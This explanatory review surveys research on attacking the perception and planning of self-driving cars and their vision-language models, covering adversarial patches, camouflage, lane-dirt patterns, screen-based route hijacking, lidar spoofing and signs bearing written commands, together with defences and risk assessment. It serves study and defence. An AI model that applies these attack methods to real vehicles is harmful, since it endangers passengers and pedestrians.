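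The models produced the unsafe advice in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with the pattern, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it. The pattern also changed their descriptions of the scene. Descriptions from Dolphins included the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the pattern and 21% with it, and under attack they often described the road as clear in fluent text.

The wrong advice typically lasted for six to eight sampled frames in a row, half a second apart, which is long enough to defeat a filter that waits for a few frames to give the same result. These timings don't quite fit together, because at 85 km/h a billboard that comes into view at 80 metres is visible for only about 3.4 seconds, or seven such frames. The percentages are rates of recommendations, not crashes.

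In their other study, Fernandez and colleagues tested patterns made for one of the three models on the other two, again in CARLA. The patterns were 73% to 91% as successful on the new models as on their original target. They transferred better between models with similar image encoders, the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers. The transfer rates were far higher than those of published sign attacks on production cars, but all three models were public and were tested on the same simulated scenes.

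Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, covered a whole simulated vehicle with a pattern and asked the driving model Dolphins about the resulting images. The attack succeeded on 78% of planning questions but only 28% of perception questions, while a random texture never succeeded. The two rates would likely be closer if the planning errors had come only from failing to see the vehicle. Checking only the model's description would probably miss many of the bad plans.

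At least one team has tested its attack on real vehicles. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first had a language model write a plausible chain of wrong reasoning, such as describing a red light as green and then making the decision that would follow. They then altered the image until a separate model matched it closely to that text. The abstract reports that route completion fell by 61.11% in the real-vehicle tests and that a vehicle drove straight into another one carrying adversarial patches. It doesn't give the vehicles' size, so they may not have been full-size cars.

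### Tipping the choice between candidate paths

Many recent single-network planners choose from a fixed set of candidate paths, sometimes thousands of them. The network gives each path a score based on the camera images, and the car follows the path with the highest score. What matters to an attacker is the gap:

margin = score of the best safe path − score of the best unsafe path

Suppose that slowing down behind a van scores 4.2 and continuing at full speed scores 4.0. If a change to the image lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.10, the margin goes from 0.20 to −0.05. These small changes switch the plan from braking to one that ends in a collision.

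Bouzidi's team built an attack called Derail that exploits this weakness. It searches for image changes that push the chosen path forwards, sideways or into sudden braking. The team knew the internals of all four planners it attacked and tested them on recorded street scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. The recorded traffic doesn't react to the planned path, so this was not a closed-loop test. The table shows the share of scenes in which the path led to a collision that was the car's fault. The two tests used different sets of scenes, so their rates without an attack differ.

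| Planner | Pixel test: no attack | Pixel test: altered pixels | Patch test: no patch | Patch test: random patch | Patch test: tuned patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Altering the pixels required access to the camera feed, so only the patches resemble a physical-world attack, and the team pasted those onto the images digitally. The patches had a much smaller effect than the altered pixels, and for GTRS-DP it was barely noticeable. Bouzidi and colleagues also report attack success rates of 51% to 69% for the tuned patches, but random patches scored 42% to 55% while causing almost no extra collisions. The collision rates are therefore a better measure of the patches' effect.

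GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense include learned safety scores, which predict whether each path would hit something or leave the road. These scores didn't prevent the attack, because they are computed from the same image features that the rest of the network uses. A separate check that measured the distance from the chosen path to obstacles, using lidar for example, would at least force the attacker to fool a second system. None of the four planners had such a check, but a complete car might, in which case these collision rates would overstate the danger.

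### From a bent lane to a chosen destination

A car's steering can't change much in a single frame, so an attacker who wants to steer it has to sustain the error over many frames. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated that a completely successful attack on one frame would move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 72 km/h. They attacked the lane centring in OpenPilot, which used a network to detect the lane lines and conventional software to steer between them. Each small swerve changed what the camera recorded next, so they simulated the car's movement while searching for a pattern that looked like dirt on a road patch.

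On 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the attack took the car out of its lane in at least 97.5% of cases, in 0.9 seconds or less on average, which is shorter than the 2.5 seconds the team assumed a driver needs to react. In a simulator, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck every time. The team then drove a full-size Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at 45 km/h past cardboard boxes at the edge of the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs under attack and in none without it. In this test, the team fed the false lane lines directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road, so it shows what the error does to a real car but not that a printed patch would cause it.

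The Camry's other safety features didn't help. Its lane departure warning also failed because it used the same lane detection. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average less than half a second before impact, and the automatic emergency brakes never engaged.

Later researchers tried to control where the car went instead of making it crash. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) had already set this goal in simulation, counting an attack as successful only if the car took the attacker's turn without a collision or a traffic offence. *Beyond Crash* extended the idea to whole routes with a system called JackZebra. The attacker drives in front of the target with a screen on the back of their vehicle. The screen shows patterns prepared in advance, each designed to make the target steer in a different direction. The system uses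 a rear-facing camera to measure how far the target has strayed from the attacker's route, then displays the pattern that best corrects the error. At red lights, the screen goes blank so that the target stops normally.

In CARLA, JackZebra brought the car to within 6 metres of the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, both with TCP and with SimLingo, a model that combines vision, language and driving. On the longest routes, which had three junctions, the attack succeeded 10 times out of 13 with each model. Some of the failures were simulator crashes or cases where the attacker's vehicle couldn't stay in front. On one route tested in 14 combinations of weather and light, the car followed the attacker all the way in 11. The attack failed twice because of heavy rain and once because of glare off the screen at sunset.

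A passenger might not notice the attack, because the car braked hard less often than in normal driving and ran no red lights, though it failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs. A filter that smooths high-contrast areas of the image reduced the attack's successes on one-junction routes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14, but in four of the five failed attacks the car still covered 98% to 99% of the attacker's route.

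The success against TCP is surprising because TCP's GPS rule had blocked the steering attacks by Wong's team. Those attacks used fixed patterns on the road, whereas JackZebra's screen stays in view and responds when the car starts to correct itself. If the rule was active in these runs, the screen overcame it. If it was not, a simple comparison with the intended route might have prevented most of the hijacks.

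The physical test was much more modest, using the small model car and phone screen indoors. The team had programmed the car to go straight, but it steered an average of 20.5 degrees left when the screen showed the "left" pattern and 13.1 degrees right when it showed the "right" pattern. The test shows that a screen can steer a small vehicle, but because the patterns appeared in a preset order, it doesn't show that a screen can guide one to a destination.

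### Whether reasoning about context helps

A model that reasons about context might recognise that a stop sign on a billboard is part of an advertisement, and might treat a bystander's sign as suspect if it tells the car to drive towards pedestrians. There is some evidence for this. When Burbano's team showed GPT-4o two simple signs telling the car to go while people were crossing, it correctly chose to stop. LeapVAD, which picks out critical objects first, gave the unsafe advice at the crossing in 68% of frames, compared with 72% and 73% for the other two models, and its advantage was larger close to the pedestrian.

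The same experiments also provide evidence against it. One sign that had failed against GPT-4o worked after a slight change of colour, with the same wording. On the robot car, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but the model still chose to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. LeapVAD was also the most vulnerable of the three models in the billboard scene, at 82%.

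At the crossing, LeapVAD's descriptions mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of attacked frames, and its advice was unsafe in 68%. These add up to 116%, so at least 16% of frames had both a mention and unsafe advice. However, Fernandez and colleagues counted mentions by searching for keywords, so a phrase like "no pedestrians ahead" may have counted as one.

Neither team ran one model on the same attacked scenes with its reasoning switched on and off, which would be a fairer test. LeapVAD differs from the other two models in its image encoder and language model as well as in how it reasons, so its results can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

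An attacker can also delay a model's answer without changing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies how text in a scene can make a robot's model reason for longer than it needs to. In a car, this could delay braking.

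## Defences and what they cost

Engineers can defend against an attack at the sensor, in the learned model, in the software that compares sources of information, or in how the car responds when something looks wrong. Sensor fixes add little delay, but each works against only a few attacks. Pulse fingerprinting, for example, makes false lidar pulses harder to inject but doesn't protect against a printed sign. If an attack leaves the sensor working normally, engineers have to change the model or check its output.

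### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks a model while it is still learning. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce its average loss L, a number that measures how far its output is from the right answer. Adversarial training first alters each image to make the loss as large as possible, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image:

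minimum over θ of: the average, over training examples (x, y), of: the maximum, over allowed changes δ, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here x is an image, y is its correct answer, and f_θ(x + δ) is the model's output for the image altered by δ. The inner maximum represents an attacker who knows the model completely. Engineers can only approximate this maximum, usually with a short gradient search, and they must choose in advance which changes to allow. A model trained against small patches may still fail against a pattern that covers a whole object.

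In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to cover both cases by putting computed patches at random positions on objects in the training images and adding a barely visible disturbance to the whole image. They then attacked the trained detector and several published defences, with full knowledge of how each one worked. The table shows average precision for detecting people, out of 100. The unattacked scores come from the images in the patch test.

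| Defence | No attack | Patch | Clothing pattern AdvTexture | Clothing pattern AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC, which masks suspected patches | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi, which removes unusually disordered areas | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| LGS, which smooths abrupt changes | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| PBCAT, adversarial training | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

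Adversarial training lowered precision on unaltered images by less than one point. It adds no delay while the car is driving, because all the extra computation happens during training. The training had to include the faint disturbance over the whole image as well as patches. A detector trained with patches alone scored 35.4 against the patch attack, no better than one with ordinary training.

The method worked less well on other detectors, one of which scored only 16.8 against AdvTexture. Li and colleagues ran almost all of their tests digitally, on pictures of people. Their only physical evidence is four videos of people in patterned clothing, and the trained detector found the people in most frames.

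Adversarial training can also reduce errors in some conditions while increasing them in others. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the OpenPilot model that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. When that vehicle was within 20 metres, their strongest attack caused an average error of 34.45 metres. Training on a mixture of attacks cut this to 5.84 metres, but at 60 to 80 metres it raised the average error under random noise from 0.14 to 43 metres. The retrained model underestimated the distance, which could cause needless braking. The three deliberate attacks caused errors below 1.5 metres at the same range, so the large figure may be a quirk of one training run.

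Training a model on too narrow a range of attacks can make it perform worse than having no defence. A stop-sign detector trained only on a sticker-type attack had a precision score of 40.8 against a different attack, while the detector without this training scored 72.7. Chen and colleagues tested their retrained models on attacked images prepared in advance, so even the good results don't show how the models would perform against newly computed attacks.

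### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

LGS shows why defences need testing against new attacks designed to evade them. Computed attack patterns often contain abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and LGS smooths the areas where it finds them. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested LGS on patches not designed to evade it. It raised precision for people from 30.7 to 71.6, averaged over 11 detectors, but this result doesn't show how well LGS would work against patches that were.

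But a pattern doesn't need abrupt changes to work, and an attacker who knows about LGS can search for a smoother one. When Li and colleagues attacked LGS with full knowledge of it, the protected detector scored 24.1, well below the 37.3 scored by the undefended detector. The earlier score of 71.6 came from a study with different images and attacks, so it can't be compared exactly with 24.1, but the comparison within Li and colleagues' study is enough to show that the defence failed.

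Testing a defence only on adversarial patterns made before it existed mostly measures how well it handles attackers who don't adapt to it. An attacker can buy the car, read the published method and search for new patterns that defeat it. Old foggy pictures remain a fair test because fog doesn't change when a carmaker improves its detector.

Even an informed test can make a defence look stronger than it is. PAD, which uses a large model to separate suspicious areas from the rest of the image, lost little of its effect in Zheng and colleagues' informed attacks. They attribute this to the difficulty of calculating useful gradients through such a complex model. As with the earlier defences that Ford's team tested, a better search may still find errors. There is better reason to expect Jedi to hold up against patches, because the disorder it looks for helps a patch work, and removing it weakens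 the attack. In Li and colleagues' tests, Jedi helped against patches but not against patterned clothing.

Many of these defences are also too slow. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image. NutNet, which had the best average precision in the benchmark at 76.5, takes about 70 milliseconds, but a camera recording 36 frames a second produces a new frame every 28 milliseconds. Faster hardware could make NutNet fast enough, but not PAD. Chen and colleagues found that simple image filters took about 20 milliseconds, while repairing an image with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) took one to two seconds. A car doing 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres during that repair.

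### Guarantees against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can cause a particular error. The proof holds even against attackers who know how the defence works, but they can choose an attack the proof doesn't cover.

One common defence copies each frame many times and blanks out, or masks, a different square in each copy. The software places the squares so that at least one completely covers any patch of the permitted size, wherever it is. The copy with the patch covered is identical to the one the software would have made if the patch weren't there. So if the detector can find a pedestrian in every masked copy of the scene without the patch, it will also find them in this copy, whatever the attacker printed. If the software accepts an object found in any copy, the patch can't hide that pedestrian.

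The proof covers only patches up to a certain size and number. It does not cover a poster over an entire stop sign, because a mask large enough to cover the poster also covers the sign. Nor does it cover camouflage over a whole car or glare across the lens. Accepting an object detected in any masked copy also gives the system more chances to accept a false one, so a defence against attacks that hide objects may make it easier for attackers to make false objects appear.

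The proof starts from the untampered scene, but on the road the software has only the frame it received, which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification for such frames. *CertMask* (2025) seeks the theoretically best set of masks for covering the possible patch positions.

The detector has to run once on each masked copy of a frame. If 36 masks cover every position, defending against one patch takes 36 runs per frame, and defending against two takes 630, one for each pair of masks. In Zheng and colleagues' test with one patch, a detector scored 32.2 without a defence, 69.2 with the certified defence ObjectSeeker, and 87.4 with NutNet, which has no guarantee. The patch wasn't designed to defeat either defence. One that was might lower NutNet's score, but it couldn't lower the part of ObjectSeeker's score that its proof covers.

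### Detecting tampering

Software can also look for signs of an attack and raise an alarm, without trying to recover the hidden object. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents such a detector for three camera attacks: sound that disturbs the image stabiliser and blurs the picture, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips, and digital changes that create ghost objects.

The attack detector AD² compares overlapping views from three cameras, and two successive frames from each camera. In normal driving, neighbouring cameras' views match where they overlap and change little within a twentieth of a second, but an attack tends to disrupt these patterns. AD² correctly classified all 4,450 test samples from the driving simulator CARLA, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each.

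The team also measured how the attacks affect two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a closed-loop test on a 1,130-metre route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic offence. The table shows the scores for the blurring attack.

| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
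| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Blurring about two frames a second was enough to cause serious driving errors in Transfuser. The results for the other two attacks were erratic, and Interfuser scored higher in some attacked runs than in its run without an attack. One route is therefore too few for precise comparisons.

Sahu and colleagues did not run AD² itself in the closed loop. Its perfect score comes from recorded images, and nobody has shown that its alarms would have prevented any of these failures. The team suggests stopping safely or switching to a backup controller after an alarm, but leaves this to future work.

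False alarms could be a problem even with a perfect test score. The test produced no false alarms on 1,780 unaltered samples, which shows with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 0.17%. At 20 checks a second, that would still allow as many as one false alarm every 30 seconds. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but it would miss an attack that blurs only every 11th frame.

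AD² learned from examples of the same three attacks it was tested on. Methods that had no such examples and looked for anything unusual detected the blur but largely failed on the subtler changes, so a new kind of attack might go unnoticed. The team assumed that the attacker doesn't know about AD² and argued that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That is plausible for the sound and electromagnetic attacks but untested.

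### Comparing sensors, maps and other vehicles

An attacker who fools one source of information may leave others intact. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes a voting scheme that relies on this. To decide whether to brake, the software compares the camera's result with the radar's. If they match, the car follows them. If they differ, the lidar's result breaks the tie, so the car always follows the majority.

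If three sensors were each wrong once in 1,000 decisions, independently of the others, their majority vote would be wrong about three times in a million. An attacker who controls one sensor cannot hide an obstacle or create a phantom one if the other two are right. Majority voting therefore avoids the trade-off between phantom and hidden obstacles that a two-sensor system faces.

Many driving decisions, such as where exactly the lane runs, have more than two possible answers. For these, Mobileye uses one system to propose a path and another to check whether it is safe. If the check fails, the car follows a path from a third system. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* explains that the company also keeps camera data separate from radar and lidar data, producing two models of the scene. False data from one group of sensors then can't corrupt the other group's model before the software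 compares them.

Mobileye's scheme requires more sensors, and each group of sensors has to work well without help from the other. The company considers the cost of lidar an obstacle to wider use. Voting also does little against an altered stop sign, which only the camera can read. Mobileye explains how the scheme should help but gives no results from attacks on it.

A map that shows a stop sign lets the car stop even when its camera detects none. Unlike the sign memory in some production cars, the map contains the sign before the car arrives. The map can also reveal a false sign, but only if it is up to date. Treating every unmapped sign as suspect would be dangerous around roadworks.

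*Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports that Mobileye gives less weight to a sign that appears to be new and that other vehicles, human-driven or automated, haven't followed. The company told Ismail that attacks using written commands would be a concern only for a system that relied solely on a model combining vision, language and action. Burbano's team tested such models without the rest of a car's software, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the company's claim.

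Past drives are weakest as evidence when they all come from one fleet. If a false sign fools every car in the fleet, the cars all respond to it as if it were real, which makes it look genuine. Human drivers provide better evidence because they don't use the fleet's detector. The first few cars to pass a new sign have no earlier behaviour to compare with. Systems in which vehicles send one another reports also need reliable communication and a way to decide which vehicles to trust, as Zhang and colleagues note in their review of sensor attacks.

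### Checking lidar against the car's own motion

Besides detecting objects with lidar, many cars use it to work out their own position by matching each scan to the previous one or to a map. False points can disrupt this matching and make the car register a sideways movement that didn't happen. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of simulated trials, compared with 22.8% for an older attack.

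Their defence, ISD-SLAM, uses sensors that measure acceleration, rotation and the turning of the wheels. Laser pulses don't affect these sensors, so the software can compare their estimate of the car's motion with the lidar's:

alarm score = w₁ × disagreement about direction + w₂ × disagreement about speed

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each disagreement counts. When the score passes a threshold, the software discards the lidar position and estimates the car's movement from the other sensors, a method called dead reckoning. The software restarts the lidar matching once the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of alarms were correct and the software caught 97% of the errors caused by spoofing. It also prevented the sudden jumps in estimated position.

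The defence needs no new hardware in most cars, but dead reckoning becomes less accurate with distance. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. An error of a tenth of a degree in the car's estimated direction would put its estimated position off by that much after about 170 metres, or 12 seconds at 50 km/h.

The team tested the attack with real equipment but the defence only in simulation, and it designed the attack before adding the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence might shift the position slowly enough to stay below the threshold. Choosing good weights is also hard for a route the engineers don't know in advance. And because motion sensors measure only the car itself, they can't detect a pedestrian hidden by a laser.

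### When the car slows down because its sources disagree

All of these checks leave the car with a decision after an alarm. Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar detects nothing. If q is the chance that the pedestrian is real, braking does less expected harm when:

q × harm of hitting the pedestrian > (1 − q) × harm of a needless stop

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should brake even when the probability that a pedestrian is there is only about one in 1,000. This rule is sensible in ordinary traffic, because disagreements within the car's perception system are rare and it loses little by stopping for them.

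Anyone who can disturb one sensor can stop a car that brakes whenever its sensors disagree. But if engineers make the car ignore such disagreements, an attacker may cause a collision by hiding a real pedestrian from one sensor. Protecting the car against attacks that hide real objects therefore makes it more vulnerable to attacks that make false ones appear, unless it can work out which sensor is right.

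Attackers can easily make a car stop needlessly. Half a second of false depth was enough in the stereo-camera test, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective against that attack. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which real objects at carefully chosen positions made planners brake or take detours unnecessarily, without any false detection. Better perception wouldn't prevent this, because the objects are really there.

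Caution can make a car drive too slowly even when no one is attacking it. Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its actions, and Sahu and colleagues credit this for its generally smaller losses under attack. But in the run without an attack, it drove so slowly and stopped so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Mobileye similarly argues that on a street lined with parked cars, a car driving slowly enough to avoid hitting any child who might run out would block traffic.

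Slowing down before deciding whether to stop is a reasonable compromise. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h needs only 36% of the original braking distance to stop. It also has more time to collect frames or view the object from another angle. An attacker can still delay the car, but a rear-end collision is less likely than with an emergency stop. Operators can limit repeated abuse by routing other cars around places where several have slowed for no visible reason, though this gives the attacker some control over where the fleet drives.

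### Defences that also prevent ordinary failures

Independent sensors probably offer the most protection against both accidents and attacks. A radar that detects a stopped vehicle through fog would help in the kind of Tesla crash that NHTSA is investigating, and it would also force an attacker to fool more than the camera. Maps also help in both cases, since either a branch or a sticker can hide a stop sign. Dead reckoning could take over when lidar matching fails in a place with few distinctive features, although Nagata and colleagues tested it only against spoofing.

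The evidence on adversarial training is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training on several kinds of attack raised the stop-sign detector's precision under random noise from 70.5 to 90.6, but training only on the sticker-type attack lowered it to 55.1. Ford's team found, using simulated fog, that random noise is a poor substitute for weather.

Training a model on bad conditions prepares it for them more reliably. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) notes that models trained only on clean images can lose more than half their accuracy under natural disturbances. It compares several remedies for traffic-sign recognition, including one that searches for difficult versions of realistic snow and rain. This method borrows adversarial training's search for worst-case inputs but allows only changes that weather could produce. For lidar, *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous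 Driving* (2026) describes training on pairs of clean and artificially degraded scans, which improved car detection overall. The test used the same six types of degradation as the training, so it doesn't show how the detector would handle other conditions, let alone a deliberate attack.

Tampering detectors could help with ordinary failures if they also detected dirt, glare or smoke, which would be useful given Tesla's trouble with degraded cameras. However, AD² was trained on only three attacks, so engineers would have to train and test it on natural faults as well. Patch certificates, the most specialised of these defences, might help with a sign that a leaf partly covers, but most of their overhead goes towards protection against patterns that ordinary traffic almost never contains.

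## How likely attacks are and how vehicle rules treat them

Most defences cost money, take time or reduce accuracy, so their value depends on how often anyone attacks a car's perception. As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone harming or robbing people in public traffic by fooling a car's perception with a computed pattern, a laser or a similar method. People who interfere with driverless cars use much simpler tools.

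### What people have done so far

*Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that Denver police believe one man has egged Waymo cars about 30 times since the company began driverless service there in September 2026. He stops his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo and sets out traffic cones, which the car treats as marking a no-entry area. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the incidents have cost Waymo roughly $2,000 in total. The district attorney's office isn't pressing charges because it found no damage, but officials are looking for another legal way to stop him. His motive is unknown, though he may resent the competition, since his car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to Lyft drivers.

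This is deliberate interference through the scene, but it isn't an attack on perception, because the Waymo correctly detects the cones and the Corolla, and its planner responds to the cones as it should. Protesters in San Francisco used the same weakness in 2023, when they stopped robotaxis by putting cones on their bonnets. Other people have set driverless cars on fire or slashed their tyres, which requires no understanding of the software.

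Jason Carr's stop-sign shirt comes closer, because he wanted the car to respond to a sign that wasn't real. But it was a stunt with an ordinary shirt, and nobody was hurt.

Research demonstrations are a separate category, although publicity can blur the difference. UC Irvine (2025) said the study of production cars by Wang's team showed the real-world implications of attacks that had previously only been theorised, and warned of cars speeding or making emergency stops for no reason. In the study's tests of hiding attacks, the researchers drove the cars themselves at 5 mph, and the attacks failed on 84 of 90 passes.

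People also tamper with signs to fool human drivers. In the German town of Haldensleben, an unknown prankster put up a convincing 70 km/h sign, and a mobile speed camera caught about 400 drivers. Auto24's *Идеальный подлог* ("The Perfect Forgery") reports that the authorities had to cancel all the fines because the police couldn't establish when the sign had appeared.

### What a lack of reports can show

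Researchers have looked for attacks on machine learning more generally. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris reviewed supposedly real-world cases from well-known papers and a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Many were academic experiments or attacks that nobody had a clear reason to carry out.

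This is fairly good evidence that damaging attacks on cars aren't common. If a tampered sign made hundreds of robotaxis fail to stop at the same junction in a day, the operator would notice, and so would many bystanders, who could film it.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence against isolated attacks. For a case to become public, the car has to do something noticeable, someone has to examine the scene before the sticker or laser is gone, and the company or the police have to disclose the cause. A car that misses an altered sign at an empty junction leaves no crash to investigate. Even in Haldensleben, where 400 drivers had passed a forged sign that anyone could read, the police couldn't work out how long it had been there.

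Driverless cars were also rare when Apruzzese and colleagues searched in 2022, so there were few targets.

### Why not just knock the sign over?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known objection to this line of research, which is that attackers have simpler options. An attacker who wants cars to crash at a junction could knock over the stop sign, put a bag over it, or cover it with a picture of a different sign. Computing a subtle pattern takes skill and effort, and the pattern may not work on the car's detector. Knocking the sign over is easier and works at every angle and in any light.

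Gilmer and colleagues add that signs already blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. A safe car must therefore cope with a missing sign even if its detector is perfect. The researchers doubt that anyone should want a detector that resists tiny malicious changes but does worse on ordinary signs.

They mainly criticised research on defences against almost invisible changes to images. They surveyed dozens of such papers and couldn't find a realistic attacker who needed the change to be invisible. They didn't argue that deliberate errors are harmless, and their broad definition of adversarial example includes obvious alterations. Their objection therefore applies most to the smallest pixel changes, and less to a poster that makes a car detect a false speed limit.

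Apruzzese and colleagues argue more generally that real attackers use whichever working strategy takes the least effort. They asked a security company for data from a detector it had in use for phishing websites, which try to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

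In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The third-place team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so a low query count doesn't mean an attack took little human effort. Papers on adversarial machine learning rarely account for that effort. Of 88 published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

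Phishing is a useful comparison because phishers are numerous and well motivated, and they still prefer crude methods. But a phisher can try thousands of pages a day and lose nothing when most fail, whereas someone at a roadside has far fewer attempts and may get caught. These limits could lead a roadside attacker to choose a crude method, such as a brick, over an adversarial pattern, or to choose something that passers-by won't notice. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove either way whether real attackers compute gradients.

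### When robustness is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues turn the objection into a sum. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of its inputs that come from attackers. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on others, and that all errors cost the same. Ignoring the extra cost of training, the robust model is worth having when:

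p × A > z

A good stop-sign detector has an A close to 1, so a defence reduces total misses only if the accuracy it loses is smaller than the share of encounters that are attacked. If a defence made cars miss one extra ordinary sign in 100,000, more than one encounter in 100,000 would have to involve a tampered sign. On the day of the attack, the tampered junction in the earlier example is well above that threshold, at nearly 90 in 100,000. If the attack happened only once a year, the average would be about one in 400,000, and the defence would cause more misses than it prevented.

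Assuming that errors caused by attacks do no more harm than ordinary ones is unsafe for cars, since an attacker can choose a junction where a miss is likely to kill someone. Raff and colleagues accept that an error caused by an attack may do orders of magnitude more harm, and their general advice is for the average company. They find robust models most useful after a theft of data and when customers receive the product and can take it apart. The second situation fits cars sold to customers quite well, but robotaxis less well, because the operator keeps the vehicle.

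### What a subtle attack offers

Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may give the attacker better deniability and last longer before anyone detects it. The deniability argument is weaker, because a stop sign lying on the ground looks as if a lorry hit it, while a printed pattern that matches a published attack is hard to explain innocently. Duration is a better argument for subtlety, because drivers report a missing sign but may ignore one with a few odd stickers.

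A subtle attack can also harm automated cars without affecting human drivers. This would be useful to someone with a grudge against one company, or to an extortionist who wanted to show control over a fleet without endangering everyone else. But the man in Denver already targets only automated cars by looking for Waymos and parking in front of them. An attack that affects only automated cars is therefore useful mainly when the attacker wants to leave before the target arrives.

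An attack with a printed pattern is also easier to repeat than knocking over signs. Once someone has a pattern that works on a car model, other people can print it, and it may work on every car with the same software. Knocking over signs works on more kinds of vehicle, but each sign takes as much effort as the last.

The attacks in the literature have these advantages to very different degrees:

| Attack | Would people overlook it? | Does it spare human drivers? | Does it work after the attacker leaves? | Evidence on production cars |
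|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knocked-over or covered sign | No | No | Yes | None needed for cars that rely on seeing the sign |
| Stickers or poster on a stop sign | Possibly, as graffiti | Mostly | Yes | One of four car models missed the sign |
| Street-art poster that cars read as a sign | Sometimes | Mostly | Yes | Two cars displayed the false sign |
| Road poster that resembles asphalt | Probably | Yes | Yes | None |
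| Roadside mirror | Possibly | Mostly | Yes | None; a research vehicle braked |
| Infrared laser aimed at a lidar | The beam, yes; the equipment, perhaps not | Yes | No | None |
| Sign with a written command | No | Mostly | Yes | None |

The street-art poster has the best combination of traits for an attacker so far. It can stay in place, it targets a function that many cars share, and it worked on both cars that researchers drove past it. An attacker can't produce a false speed limit by knocking something over. They could put up a forged sign, as in Haldensleben, but that would fool people too. The poster's weak point is that neither test car was shown to slow down.

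Laser attacks on lidar are harder to carry out, because someone has to bring specialised equipment to the roadside and keep it aimed at a passing car. But they may be able to hide a pedestrian from the car, which no crude method can do without physically blocking the view. The requirement to cope with missing signs doesn't help here, because a car can store the locations of stop signs on a map but not those of pedestrians.

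### Rating effort instead of counting accidents

Accident frequencies are little help in estimating the risk of attacks that hardly anyone has tried. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering, uses attack feasibility instead, an estimate of how easy the attack would be. Engineers identify what could go wrong, rate the harm from negligible to severe, trace the paths an attacker could take, and rate each path's feasibility from very low to high. They then combine harm and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.

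The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. In the most detailed one, engineers add up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and prepare the attack | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
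| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
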